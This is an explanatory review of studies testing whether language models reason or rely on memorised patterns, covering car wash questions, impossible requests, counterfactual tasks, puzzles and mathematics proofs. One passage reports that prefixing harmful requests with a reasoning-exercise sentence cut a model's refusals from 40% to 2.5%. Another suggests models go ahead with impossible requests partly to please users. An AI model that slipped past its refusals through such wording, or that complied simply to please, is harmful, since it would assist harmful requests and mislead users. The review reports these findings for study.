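| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |

All ten models acted on a condition that was absent more often than they missed one that applied. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, so it would have come first on an ordinary test, but it came fourth in selectivity. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the cautious option whether or not there was a reason to.

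Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters. However, a new group of people would probably score lower than these raters did, because the set excludes scenarios on which these raters disagreed. The margins of error for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also include the human score. GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout are far enough below it that a somewhat lower human score would make little difference.

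One kind of mistake is more serious than the other. Someone who walks to the car wash without the car can't wash it, but someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card still gets the gift card. A model with a high p_R may therefore understand the situation but be more cautious than most people. Selectivity is useful because it measures whether the answer changes with the condition. By that measure, even GPT-5.4, at 0.610, was responding to the conditions much of the time.

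Presence conditions were again the hardest. Across the ten models, p_A was 0.73 on these scenarios and at least 0.92 on each of the other kinds. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. There are only 16 presence scenarios. On these, GPT-5.4 chose the right action in 47% of its answers and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right every time.

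Models that miss a condition can usually use it once the text states it. Li and colleagues added a clause to each scenario, such as one saying that the couch was far too heavy to carry. Llama 4 Scout then chose correctly 97% of the time, compared with 81% when the added clause was irrelevant, such as one about the couch's fabric. GPT-4 had shown a similar pattern in the stories about transparent containers.

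### Changing the distance

A model's choice between two options shows which one it prefers but not by how much. Li and colleagues measured the strength of the preference in seven models with published weights. Their score is the log-probability of "walk" as the next word of the answer minus that of "drive", so a positive score means the model prefers walking.

They calculated this score for a trip to the car wash at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. For comparison, they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near and driving if it is far. If a model treats having the car there as a requirement, distance should not affect its answer about the car wash, so the score should stay below zero at every distance.

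The scores for three of the models show what happened instead.

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Distance at which it first favours driving for coffee | Distance at which it first favours driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B treated the need for the car as one consideration to weigh against the distance. It preferred walking less strongly for the car wash than for coffee, and it switched to driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and 5 for coffee. But its score of +4.9 for a car wash 10 metres away means that it gave "walk" about 134 times the probability of "drive", and it would have recommended walking a kilometre to wash a car.

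In all seven models, the car wash curve fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee shop curve and was lower by a roughly constant amount. Two further scenarios, a petrol station and a tyre shop, gave similar results. The correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 in all 21 combinations of model and scenario.

GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash at every distance and in all six wordings of the original question, so it would pass an ordinary test. But its curve had the same slope as the others, and its preference for walking was so weak, even for coffee 10 metres away, that a small shift was enough to reverse it. When Wunderlich had the same model write an answer and a reason, it was right only once in ten tries.

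A model's curve can slope even when all its answers are right. Two other series varied the price at a shop that couldn't provide the service and the distance someone would have to carry a heavy purchase. The curves sloped there too, but most of the models gave the right answer at every point because the condition shifted the whole curve far enough. In the car wash series, the shift was too small to outweigh a short distance. The scores measure the answer a model would give immediately, with no chain of thought, and none of the seven models was among the strongest available in 2026.

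### Requests that cannot succeed

One of the two options in the car wash question works, but nobody could carry out any of the 1,145 requests in SaliTrap, a benchmark from July 2026. Wu, Xue and colleagues wrote the requests to look like ordinary planning problems, with an average of six numbers each (*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, 2026). The requests involve, for example, carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water, buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. To pass, a model must point out the problem and not go on to give a plan or calculation that assumes the request is possible.

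Of the twelve models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap on 54.8% of the items. GPT-5.5 avoided it on 45.5%, and the weakest model, MiniMax-M2.7, on 8.8%. The models avoided it less often on items with more numbers, which fits the idea that numbers lead models to calculate.

These percentages do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected the items for their difficulty. They tried each candidate on a model and kept it only if the model failed. If the model succeeded, they had another model rewrite the candidate to hide the problem better. They used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for this. All four were also among the twelve models they tested, so the selection may have made the test harder for these four than for the other eight.

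The scoring is also strict, because a response that goes ahead with the request counts as a failure even if it includes a warning. GLM-5.1 avoided the trap on 27.1% of the items, and on 44.0% it noticed the problem but went ahead. Some of those responses may reflect a tendency to please the user more than a failure to understand, since a person might also point out a problem and then do the sums they were asked for.

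Wu and colleagues tested whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge or had it and failed to use it. For the cases in which four models had noticed the problem and gone ahead anyway, they asked only about the impossible fact, leaving out the errand and the numbers. All four models answered correctly in more than 90% of the cases. Two of them, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2, did about as well when given the full request and only a mild hint to consider whether it was feasible.

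Wu and colleagues conclude that the framing of the task suppresses knowledge the models have. This is convincing for the cases they retested, but the models had already mentioned the problem in their first response in those cases, so it is not surprising that they could state it again. The cases in which a model completed the whole task without objecting are more revealing, and they made up 31.1% of the items for Claude Opus 4.7 and 59.7% for DeepSeek R1. Wu and colleagues did not retest these cases, so the models may or may not have had the knowledge in them.

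### Whether a better prompt helps

The first attempts to fix the car wash failure looked very successful. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of six prompts, using a version of the question in which the car wash was 100 metres away.

| Addition to the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| An instruction to act as an expert adviser | 0% |
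| The adviser instruction, with facts about the user and the car | 30% |
| The adviser instruction, with a four-step method | 85% |
| The adviser instruction, the method and the facts | 95% |
| All of these, with further background | 100% |

The four-step method had the language model set out the situation, the task, the action and the result. The added facts included the car's model and that it was parked in the user's driveway. These facts helped much less than the method, which is striking because they included the car's location. The language model still had to infer that the car needed to be somewhere else. Jo compares this to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is that a reasoning system needs some way to tell which of the many unmentioned facts are relevant.

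Whether the model answered correctly seems to have depended on how it described the task. Under the four-step method alone, it described the task mainly in terms of the car in all 17 correct answers, for example as getting the car to the car wash, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car must get to the car wash, the rest of the answer can draw on that requirement.

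The order of the steps matters too, because reasoning that comes after the answer cannot improve it. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tried the same short prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was right in all 100 tries. Jo then tested the four-step method inside the prompt of an interview-coaching product, which had more than 60 lines and included an instruction to lead with specifics. Accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. In one response from a related test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, and ended by telling the user to drive.

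Neither experiment included a question where the right answer was to walk. A prompt that made the model say "drive" to everything would have produced the same scores. Wu and colleagues also found large gains from prompting models to check whether a request was feasible, but they did not report how the same prompts affected feasible requests.

Li and colleagues tested three prompts on each of four models using the pairs in CORE-100, a total of twelve comparisons planned in advance. They asked each model to think step by step, to list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed, or to break the goal into steps and resources. After correction for the number of comparisons, the only reliable improvement came from breaking down the goal, which raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. Six of the twelve estimated effects were negative.

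A fourth prompt, not part of the planned comparisons, was an instruction to imagine that the most important resource or place was missing. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 became 31 percentage points more likely to choose the cautious option when there was no need for it, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its accuracy on the questions where the condition applied hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have detected the harm.

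Total scores can also hide where a change comes from. On HOB, asking Llama 4 Scout to list conditions raised the share of questions it answered correctly in all ten tries from 51.2% to 57.8%. The gain came largely from questions where the condition had been removed. On the questions where a condition applied, which the prompt was meant to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

Jo's results differ from those on CORE-100 partly because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed Jo's question every time, leaving much room for improvement, whereas the four models in the paired test already chose correctly on 87% to 100% of the questions where a condition applied. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.4 still missed about half of the presence conditions, yet listing conditions raised its overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

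The format may explain more, because CORE-100 asks for the answer on the first line, and Jo's follow-up suggests that putting the answer first can undo the benefit of reasoning. DeepSeek R1 would avoid this problem because it reasons before it starts its visible answer. It was the only model that clearly improved, though it was also harmed most by a badly chosen prompt. The evidence so far is that prompts can get a model to the right answer on a particular question, but there is little sign that they make models better at telling when a condition applies.

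Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) report much greater harm from prompting in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. They tried the same four kinds of prompt on ten models, using a different, earlier set of scenarios. Prompting raised average accuracy by at most four percentage points where a condition applied, but made the models far more likely to act on conditions that were absent. Letting four reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1, think for longer made almost no difference. With reasoning switched on, each was right on at most 22% of the questions without a condition.

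That last figure is hard to reconcile with CORE-100, where Claude Opus 4.6 was right on 82% of such questions and DeepSeek R1 on 88%. The two sets differ in both scenarios and grading. A simple program read the chosen option on CORE-100, while an AI judge graded the responses in the earlier set. AI judges can make the same mistake that these tests study. In a separate check for *The Model Says Walk*, GPT-5.4 graded responses with a note of the original condition beside them. When the condition had been removed from the question, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When it was given only the question, the right answer and the response, it graded all 480 responses correctly. Grading errors of this kind may account for much of the harm in the earlier set.

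These results are all for models released before September 2026, and newer ones may do better. In Wunderlich's ten tries, Claude Opus 4.5 never answered the car wash question correctly, and the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, always did. Because the question spread widely, it may also be in a newer model's training data, and the model could answer "drive" from memory. Asking it about the gift card would be a simple way to check.

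## Unfamiliar tasks with changed rules, altered wording or no known solution

To keep a model from answering from memory, an experimenter can change one rule of a task that models do well, so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. For example, the experimenter can ask for 27 + 62 and specify that both numbers are in base 9.

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, so a column carries when it reaches nine. The right-hand column, 7 + 2, comes to nine, so it leaves 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1, also comes to nine, so it leaves 0 and carries 1, making the answer 100. Converting to base 10 confirms this. In base 9, 27 is 2 × 9 + 7, or 25, and 62 is 6 × 9 + 2, or 56. They add up to 81, which is 9 × 9, or 100 in base 9.

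The procedure is the same in both bases except for the point at which a column carries. Someone who understands carrying can adjust, perhaps slowly, but a model that has memorised sums will answer 89, which isn't a possible number in base 9.

### Eleven tasks with a changed rule

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023; not the SaliTrap team) built eleven tests on this idea. Each test keeps the procedure but changes one assumption that people normally take for granted. A model that fails may have missed the instruction, so they also asked an easier question that depends on the new rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next (the number after 28, for example, is 30). GPT-4 got 90% of these questions right but only 38.6% of the base-9 sums, so missing the instruction can't explain most of its errors.

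The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on each test, with a range where the experimenters tried several changes. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning on every test except program writing.

| Task | What changed | Usual version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists start at position 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
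| Writing a program | The same | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | The order of the words | 76% | 66–70% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Placing objects by compass direction | The directions are swapped or rotated | 98% | 9–71% |
| Drawing an object with code | The object is upside down or on its side | 86% | 47–52% |
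| Finding guitar chords | Some strings have a different tuning | 42.5% | 10–25.8% |
| Naming a note in a famous melody | The melody is in another key | 64.3% | 44.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One attribute follows a new rule | 100% | 61% |

The chess score is close to the 50% expected from guessing, although GPT-4 always knew where the swapped pieces stood.

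In these older results, GPT-4 did better when the changed version of a task was itself fairly common. It scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, and its best score on a retuned guitar came with a popular alternative tuning. This pattern points to memory rather than a general procedure for carrying, which wouldn't depend on how often a base appears in print.

But GPT-4 did more than recite. Its score in base 9 rose to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples. Models that did better on the usual version of a task also tended to do better on the changed one, which suggests that some of the skill carried over. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

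A lower score may also mean that the changed task is harder. Sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average. A musician naming a note in an unfamiliar key may recall it in the familiar key and then shift it, which adds a step. Wu and colleagues acknowledge both points, and hypothesize that people could adapt to the changed rules with enough time. In at least one of the tests, people would probably do worse too. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* that people reason more reliably when the content of a problem supports the logic. GPT-4's drop on premises that contradict common sense may therefore be partly due to an error that people also make.

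There seems to be no full rerun of the eleven tests on current models, and related tests from 2025 gave mixed results. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the rules contradicted known facts, and a smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), the larger reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were almost always right when a question changed something in a program and asked what would follow, but they were right less than half the time when they first had to work backwards from what the program had done. Their results on the first kind of question, which is closer to base-9 addition, show that by 2025 some models could reliably follow a stated change, at least in code.

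### A reordered alphabet, and whether it requires counting

The question of difficulty led to a long dispute about letter puzzles. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moved one place forward in the alphabet. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu of the University of California, Los Angeles, reported that GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of these puzzles.

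Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, suspected that GPT-3 was relying on familiar material, so they reordered the alphabet. One of their alphabets begins x y l k w b f z t n and ends o p d i c s e. If b f z t changes to b f z n, because n follows t, then p d i c should change to p d i s. A model that falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer p d i d.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave puzzles like this to 263 people and three GPT models, with some alphabets made of symbols instead of letters. Across all the alphabets, people solved 75.4% of the simplest puzzles and GPT-4 solved 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with less familiar ones. The gap between people and GPT-4 was smaller on puzzles with an extra complication, such as a longer or reversed string,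 where people solved 35.8% and GPT-4 solved 27.1%.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new puzzles mostly tested counting. They argued that a model must convert each letter to its position in the new alphabet to solve them, and that language models were known to count badly. They therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, which it used to find the positions, so that b f z t became 6, 7, 8, 9 and p d i c became 21, 22, 23, 24. With this help, GPT-4 did about as well as people, but it did significantly worse without it.

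However, GPT-4's improvement with code could come from either its ability to count or its written reasoning. The version without code was instructed to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning as well.

Lewis and Mitchell also deny that the puzzles require counting. A solver can see that f follows b in a reordered alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter. They had asked GPT-4 directly which letter came next in each reordered alphabet, and it was right every time. This is a strong reply for puzzles that move one place along the alphabet. Counting is a more plausible obstacle in puzzles that skip letters, which were also harder for people.

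Other experiments by Lewis and Mitchell avoid the problem because they don't involve an alphabet. In one, the solver fills in the missing digit in a grid of nine, normally in the bottom right-hand corner. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's accuracy was 71.5% with the usual gap and 77.1% with the moved one. GPT-4 could identify where the gap was, so it had not misread the grid. In another experiment, GPT-4 had to pick which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. It was right every time when the correct story came first and 72% of the time when it came second. The order made no difference to people.

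An inability to count letters can't explain either result. The grid may still be harder for a language model than for a person, because the model can fill the gap by continuing the text only if the gap comes last. But a reader who has worked out the pattern can fill any gap, and GPT-4 often couldn't.

More recent models have made this dispute largely outdated. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five of these models the puzzles that Webb and colleagues had used.

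| Model | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

The people Webb and colleagues tested scored 51.5% on the puzzles with letters two places apart, and only GLM-5.3 scored lower.

The averages make some models look better than they are. One of the six puzzle types, removing a repeated letter, requires no knowledge of the alphabet's order. When the task was to find and replace a letter that was out of order, which does depend on the new alphabet, and the letters were two places apart, Kimi-K3 was right on 48% of puzzles, GLM-5.3 on 7% and Qwen3.8-27B on 3%. GPT-5.4 scored at least 93% on every type.

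All the puzzles used the same reordered alphabet, which had been public for years, so memory may have helped. Still, GPT-5.4's consistency across puzzle types suggests that it can apply an unfamiliar order almost without error.

### A family puzzle in which only the numbers change

Any change of rule may also make a task harder. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by changing only the numbers in a puzzle called "Alice in Wonderland". Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1 regardless of N, because Alice is also her brother's sister. If she has three brothers and six sisters, for example, the answer is seven.

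The same reasoning solves every version of this problem, whereas Ullman's changes to the false-belief stories made the usual answer wrong. The experimenters wrote four versions with numbers no larger than seven and gave each model every version at least 30 times. Only three models averaged above 40% correct: GPT-4o (58.9%), Claude 3 Opus (50.7%) and GPT-4 (48.0%). Accuracy varied widely between versions. GPT-4 was almost always right on one and almost always wrong on another, which would not be expected of a model that had represented the family.

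The experimenters also asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total. The answer is again M + 1. Models that almost always failed the original puzzle did well on this question, so they could handle the numbers, add one and count Alice as a girl. In the original puzzle, they failed to consider the family from the brother's position.

Nezhurina and colleagues published the puzzle in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June, solved it almost every time, even when Bob replaced Alice. It did badly on a closely related puzzle that included both Alice and Bob and had not yet been published. The researchers suspect that the original puzzle was in the model's training data. To show that this could produce such a pattern, they fine-tuned a small Llama model on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy on that puzzle rose from almost zero to almost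 perfect, but it still did badly on the related one. Their explanation is therefore possible, but a month is a short time for a new puzzle to get into a model's training data.

Reasoning models did better but were not reliable. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek R1 was right 58.8% of the time and o1-mini 52.9%, and their accuracy again varied widely with the numbers used. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged more than 70% on this and two harder versions, and their accuracy varied little with the numbers. The study was finalized in January 2026, but its models are much older than the current ones, so it is better evidence that high average scores can hide this kind of failure than that the failure still exists.

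### Sentence structure with and without sense

A model may also respond to the structure of a sentence more than to its meaning. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a name and another verb. If many questions about countries have this structure, a model could learn to answer any question that has it with a country. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same structure but makes no sense.

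To study the effect under controlled conditions, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence structure. They then changed the sentences and measured how often the models still gave the answer from training.

| Version of the sentence | 1 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
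| Original wording | 93% | 94% |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 91% | 93% |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 90% | 93% |
| Key words replaced by random words | 24% | 13% |
| Same meaning, different structure | 53% | 84% |
| Structure from another kind of fact | 42% | 40% |

The models hardly distinguished between synonyms and antonyms, which suggests that the meaning of those words had little influence on their answers. They were much less likely to answer complete nonsense. At least for these models, the figures for random words don't support Zewe's statement in an MIT News article that models often still gave the correct answer when the question made no sense.

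The training also encouraged the shortcut. To avoid giving other clues, Shaib and colleagues had worded every sentence to express only that two things were connected. The structure was therefore the only sign of whether the right answer for a place was its country or something else. This experiment shows that a model can learn such a shortcut, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models they had not trained, including GPT-4o. They first sorted sentence structures by whether the model had succeeded with them, then found that it did worse on reworded versions of the structures it had failed on. Some of that difference would appear even if the model used no shortcut. They call the results for GPT-4o speculative because they don't know what it was trained on. They did not test reasoning models.

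Their test of harmful requests is more convincing. One of the OLMo-2 models refused 40% of 1,000 such requests. When the experimenters put a sentence typical of reasoning exercises in front of the same requests, it refused only 2.5%. A sentence typical of maths exercises raised refusals to 48%. The model's behaviour depended on wording unrelated to the request.

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the meaningful words in a text with invented ones, kept the grammar, and asked models to translate the result into English. In one passage from an unpublished text, "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", which a model translated as "He dragged a spare chair". The sentence alone could mean almost anything, so the model must have used the surrounding sentences, which were also full of invented words.

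Memory can explain some of Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas's examples. A model restored the opening of Lewis Carroll's poem *Jabberwocky* with almost every word blanked out, but the poem is famous. To rule out memory, they used texts so recent that no model could have trained on them. In one, a person had bought meat in the Netherlands that turned out to be breakfast bacon, and wanted to know if it was safe to eat raw. From the blanked-out version, OpenAI's o3 produced a question about whether the flavour enhancer MSG was safe to eat in the United States. When they restored the single word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef instead, and the rest of the story was almost right.

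A sports report from the day of the test shows more clearly what the models could and could not recover. Its writer argued that an American football team was paying for a player at his peak and should remember his seven mediocre earlier seasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the subject as football, helped by the numbers, which the experimenters had left in. It also recovered the detail that a team was offering the player a one-year deal for $12 million. But it turned the mediocre seasons into seasons of "steady growth", which undermines the writer's argument.

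Gemini used what it had learned about football contracts to describe a typical case, whereas a situation model would represent the particular one. Such errors show that a plausible, detailed account can come largely from knowing what usually happens. But so many words were missing that the particular case often couldn't be recovered, so Gemini might still read the original report correctly.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas instead argue that pattern matching is an ingredient of intelligence, not an alternative to it, and that people also do it when they use the surrounding words to read a blurred one. Their examples make it hard to maintain that models only repeat stored phrases, since nobody had written about a "ghanc zawk" before. But they published only a handful of examples and a rough measure of similarity for a larger set, so it isn't clear how often a translation preserves the points that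 matter.

Their experiment also makes the answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" less strange. A model that treats the sentence as a garbled question will guess the original, and "Where is Paris located?" is a reasonable guess. That guess is right if someone has asked for a translation, but wrong if the model should point out that the question makes no sense. An experimenter would have to give a model both tasks to find out whether it can tell them apart, much as the paired car wash questions include a case where walking is right.

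### Problems that nobody had solved

In all these tests, the experimenters already knew the answer, and something similar may have been in the training data. An unsolved problem in mathematics has no published solution to copy. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented an internal model's solutions to ten such problems. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* followed on 6 October with a much larger set.

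OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the October release contained 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs.

Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that each step follows from the previous ones. Leech and colleagues put the share of problems with a complete Lean proof at 42%. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) counts 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or about 22%. The percentages differ mainly because there are roughly two manuscripts per problem. All ten August results had a Lean proof.

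A proof is much harder to get right by accident than a question with two possible answers. Text that only sounds mathematical will not pass the check, because each definition has to be used correctly at every step. The model could still have taken individual methods from its training data, as human mathematicians take methods from the literature, but it had to combine them in a way not yet published for that problem. It could also have found some answers by trying many candidates. This is most plausible for counterexamples, since a single case can refute a general statement, but Leech and colleagues found that these made up only 21% of the results.

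The proofs are therefore the strongest evidence from these tests that a language model can use abstract concepts in situations that are new to it. The model failed to solve about 3,600 other problems, but this hardly weakens the evidence, since mathematicians had not solved them either. However, because the proofs are the successes from a large number of attempts, they don't show how often the model makes mistakes along the way.

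They also don't show how well the same model understands everyday situations. A mathematical problem states its definitions and assumptions, and a computer can check the result. Someone who asks whether to walk to the car wash doesn't mention that the car has to be there, and no program will reject the reply "walk". A model must notice that something is missing before it can reason about it. In a story, it must also work out which of many ordinary facts have changed, such as whether Ana's key is still in the box.

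Skill at mathematics does not guarantee skill at reasoning about everyday situations. Nezhurina and colleagues found an extreme case in a 32-billion-parameter model based on Qwen and trained on DeepSeek R1's written reasoning. It scored 94.3% on a set of 500 difficult maths problems but only 0.3% on the puzzle about Alice's friends, which requires adding one. The model behind OpenAI's proofs is far stronger and might solve the puzzle easily, but only a test on everyday situations could establish that.

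## Whether a model can judge and apply what it has written

A computer can check a proof in Lean, but only a reader or the writer can check most text. People who write well about something usually understand it. Someone who has written a detective story, for example, can say who committed the crime and why the butler could not have done it. Good writing is weaker evidence of understanding in a language model, because training rewards the model directly for producing likely text and only indirectly for being able to answer questions about that text.

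The two abilities also make different demands. A model writing a story about a box can leave out any event it would handle badly without the reader noticing, but a question about the story may concern any detail. Other tasks are easier to judge than to do. Most people can hear that two lines don't rhyme, but a poet writing lines that rhyme has to plan the end of a line before reaching it. So there is no reason to expect one ability to always be stronger than the other.

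### Answering questions about its own story

West and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models can write better than they understand. In one of their examples, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the friends had sketched only one design.

Their hypothesis compares a model with people. Let g be a score for producing answers to a task t, and u a score for understanding answers of that kind. If a person and a model produce equally good answers, the person should understand them better by some clear margin ε:

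g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

A model can understand quite well and still fit this hypothesis, as long as a person who wrote equally well would understand more.

West and colleagues first used 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote answers, which paid workers judged, and then tried to choose the right answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one model did better than people at writing answers and worse at choosing them. On seven sets, both did. GPT-4's accuracy at choosing the right summary of an article was 100% when the other options were off topic, but 19% when they were wrong in subtle ways. People stayed accurate with both kinds.

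In the second test, the models answered questions about passages they had just written. For example, a model expanded a summary into an article and then picked the best summary of that article. The test counted only passages that people had judged correct. Both models often made mistakes, and people who read the same passages answered more accurately.

The comparison with humans is weaker than it looks. In the first test, the "human" answers were reference answers supplied with the tasks, and different people took the multiple-choice test. In the second, West and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people would answer questions about their own writing almost perfectly, which is reasonable for a short passage. They also report a similar gap for images, but one model drew the pictures and others answered the questions, so this result shows little about a single model's abilities.

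They suggest several causes but don't test them. One is the training objective. Another is that a model learns from many authors at once, so it may imitate a type of document more closely than it follows the details of any one document.

### When an exam for people works for a model

An exam covers only a few of the possible questions about a subject, but examiners treat a good score as evidence that a student understands the rest. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumption behind this practice.

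Let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as all the poems that might or might not be haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each string a 1 if it counts as a valid case and a 0 if it doesn't:

f: X → {0, 1}

One interpretation, f*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold, so every f in F_h other than f* is a human misunderstanding. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings that distinguishes f* from all of these misunderstandings:

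If f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

Suppose a haiku is any poem with three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and people misunderstand this in only two ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think any three-line poem counts. Suppose also that a model has a misunderstanding that no person has, and accepts a haiku only if it ends in a full stop.

| Poem | Correct answer | Person who expects 5-8-5 | Person who accepts any three lines | Model that requires a full stop |
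|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5, with a full stop | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku | Haiku |
| 5-8-5, with a full stop | Not a haiku | Haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |
| 5-7-5, without a full stop | Haiku | Not a haiku | Haiku | Not a haiku |

The second poem is a keystone set by itself, because both kinds of mistaken person get it wrong. Among people, only those who understand haiku would pass an exam with this one question. The model would also pass, but it would then reject the third poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the façades of Potemkin villages. Formally, the model's interpretation f agrees with f* on every string in S but differs from it on at least one other string. Any string on which they differ is a potemkin.

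Let F_l be the set of interpretations that language models might hold. Mancoridis and colleagues show that a keystone set S is a valid test for models if F_l = F_h, meaning that models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. This condition is stricter than necessary, because the test would also work if every misunderstanding in F_l happened to produce a wrong answer to some question in S. But examiners choose questions to catch people's mistakes, and if models make different ones, there is no reason to rely on the test to catch them.

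### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkins using 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The keystone for each concept was its definition. Seven models wrote 224 definitions in total, of which 94.2% were correct. The models then had to say whether an example was a true case of the concept, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it became a true or false case.

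In one exchange, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme. Here its judgement was better than its writing, the opposite of what happened with the story about the house.

The potemkin rate is the share of such tasks a model gets wrong, counting only concepts it has defined correctly. For classification, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled this share. A model that guessed would be wrong half the time, so its score would be 1. The table also gives the classification errors before doubling.

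| Model | Classifying (doubled) | Share of classifications wrong | Writing an example | Editing an example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | About 29% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | About 25% | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | About 27% | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | About 29% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | About 24% | 0.39 | 0.52 |
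| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 33% | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Overall | 0.55 | About 28% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The 0.55 is double the models' error rate, so they were right on about 72% of the examples. If a model knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, 0.55 would be the share it guessed. The error rates for writing and editing are not doubled, so models made errors 40% of the time on those tasks.

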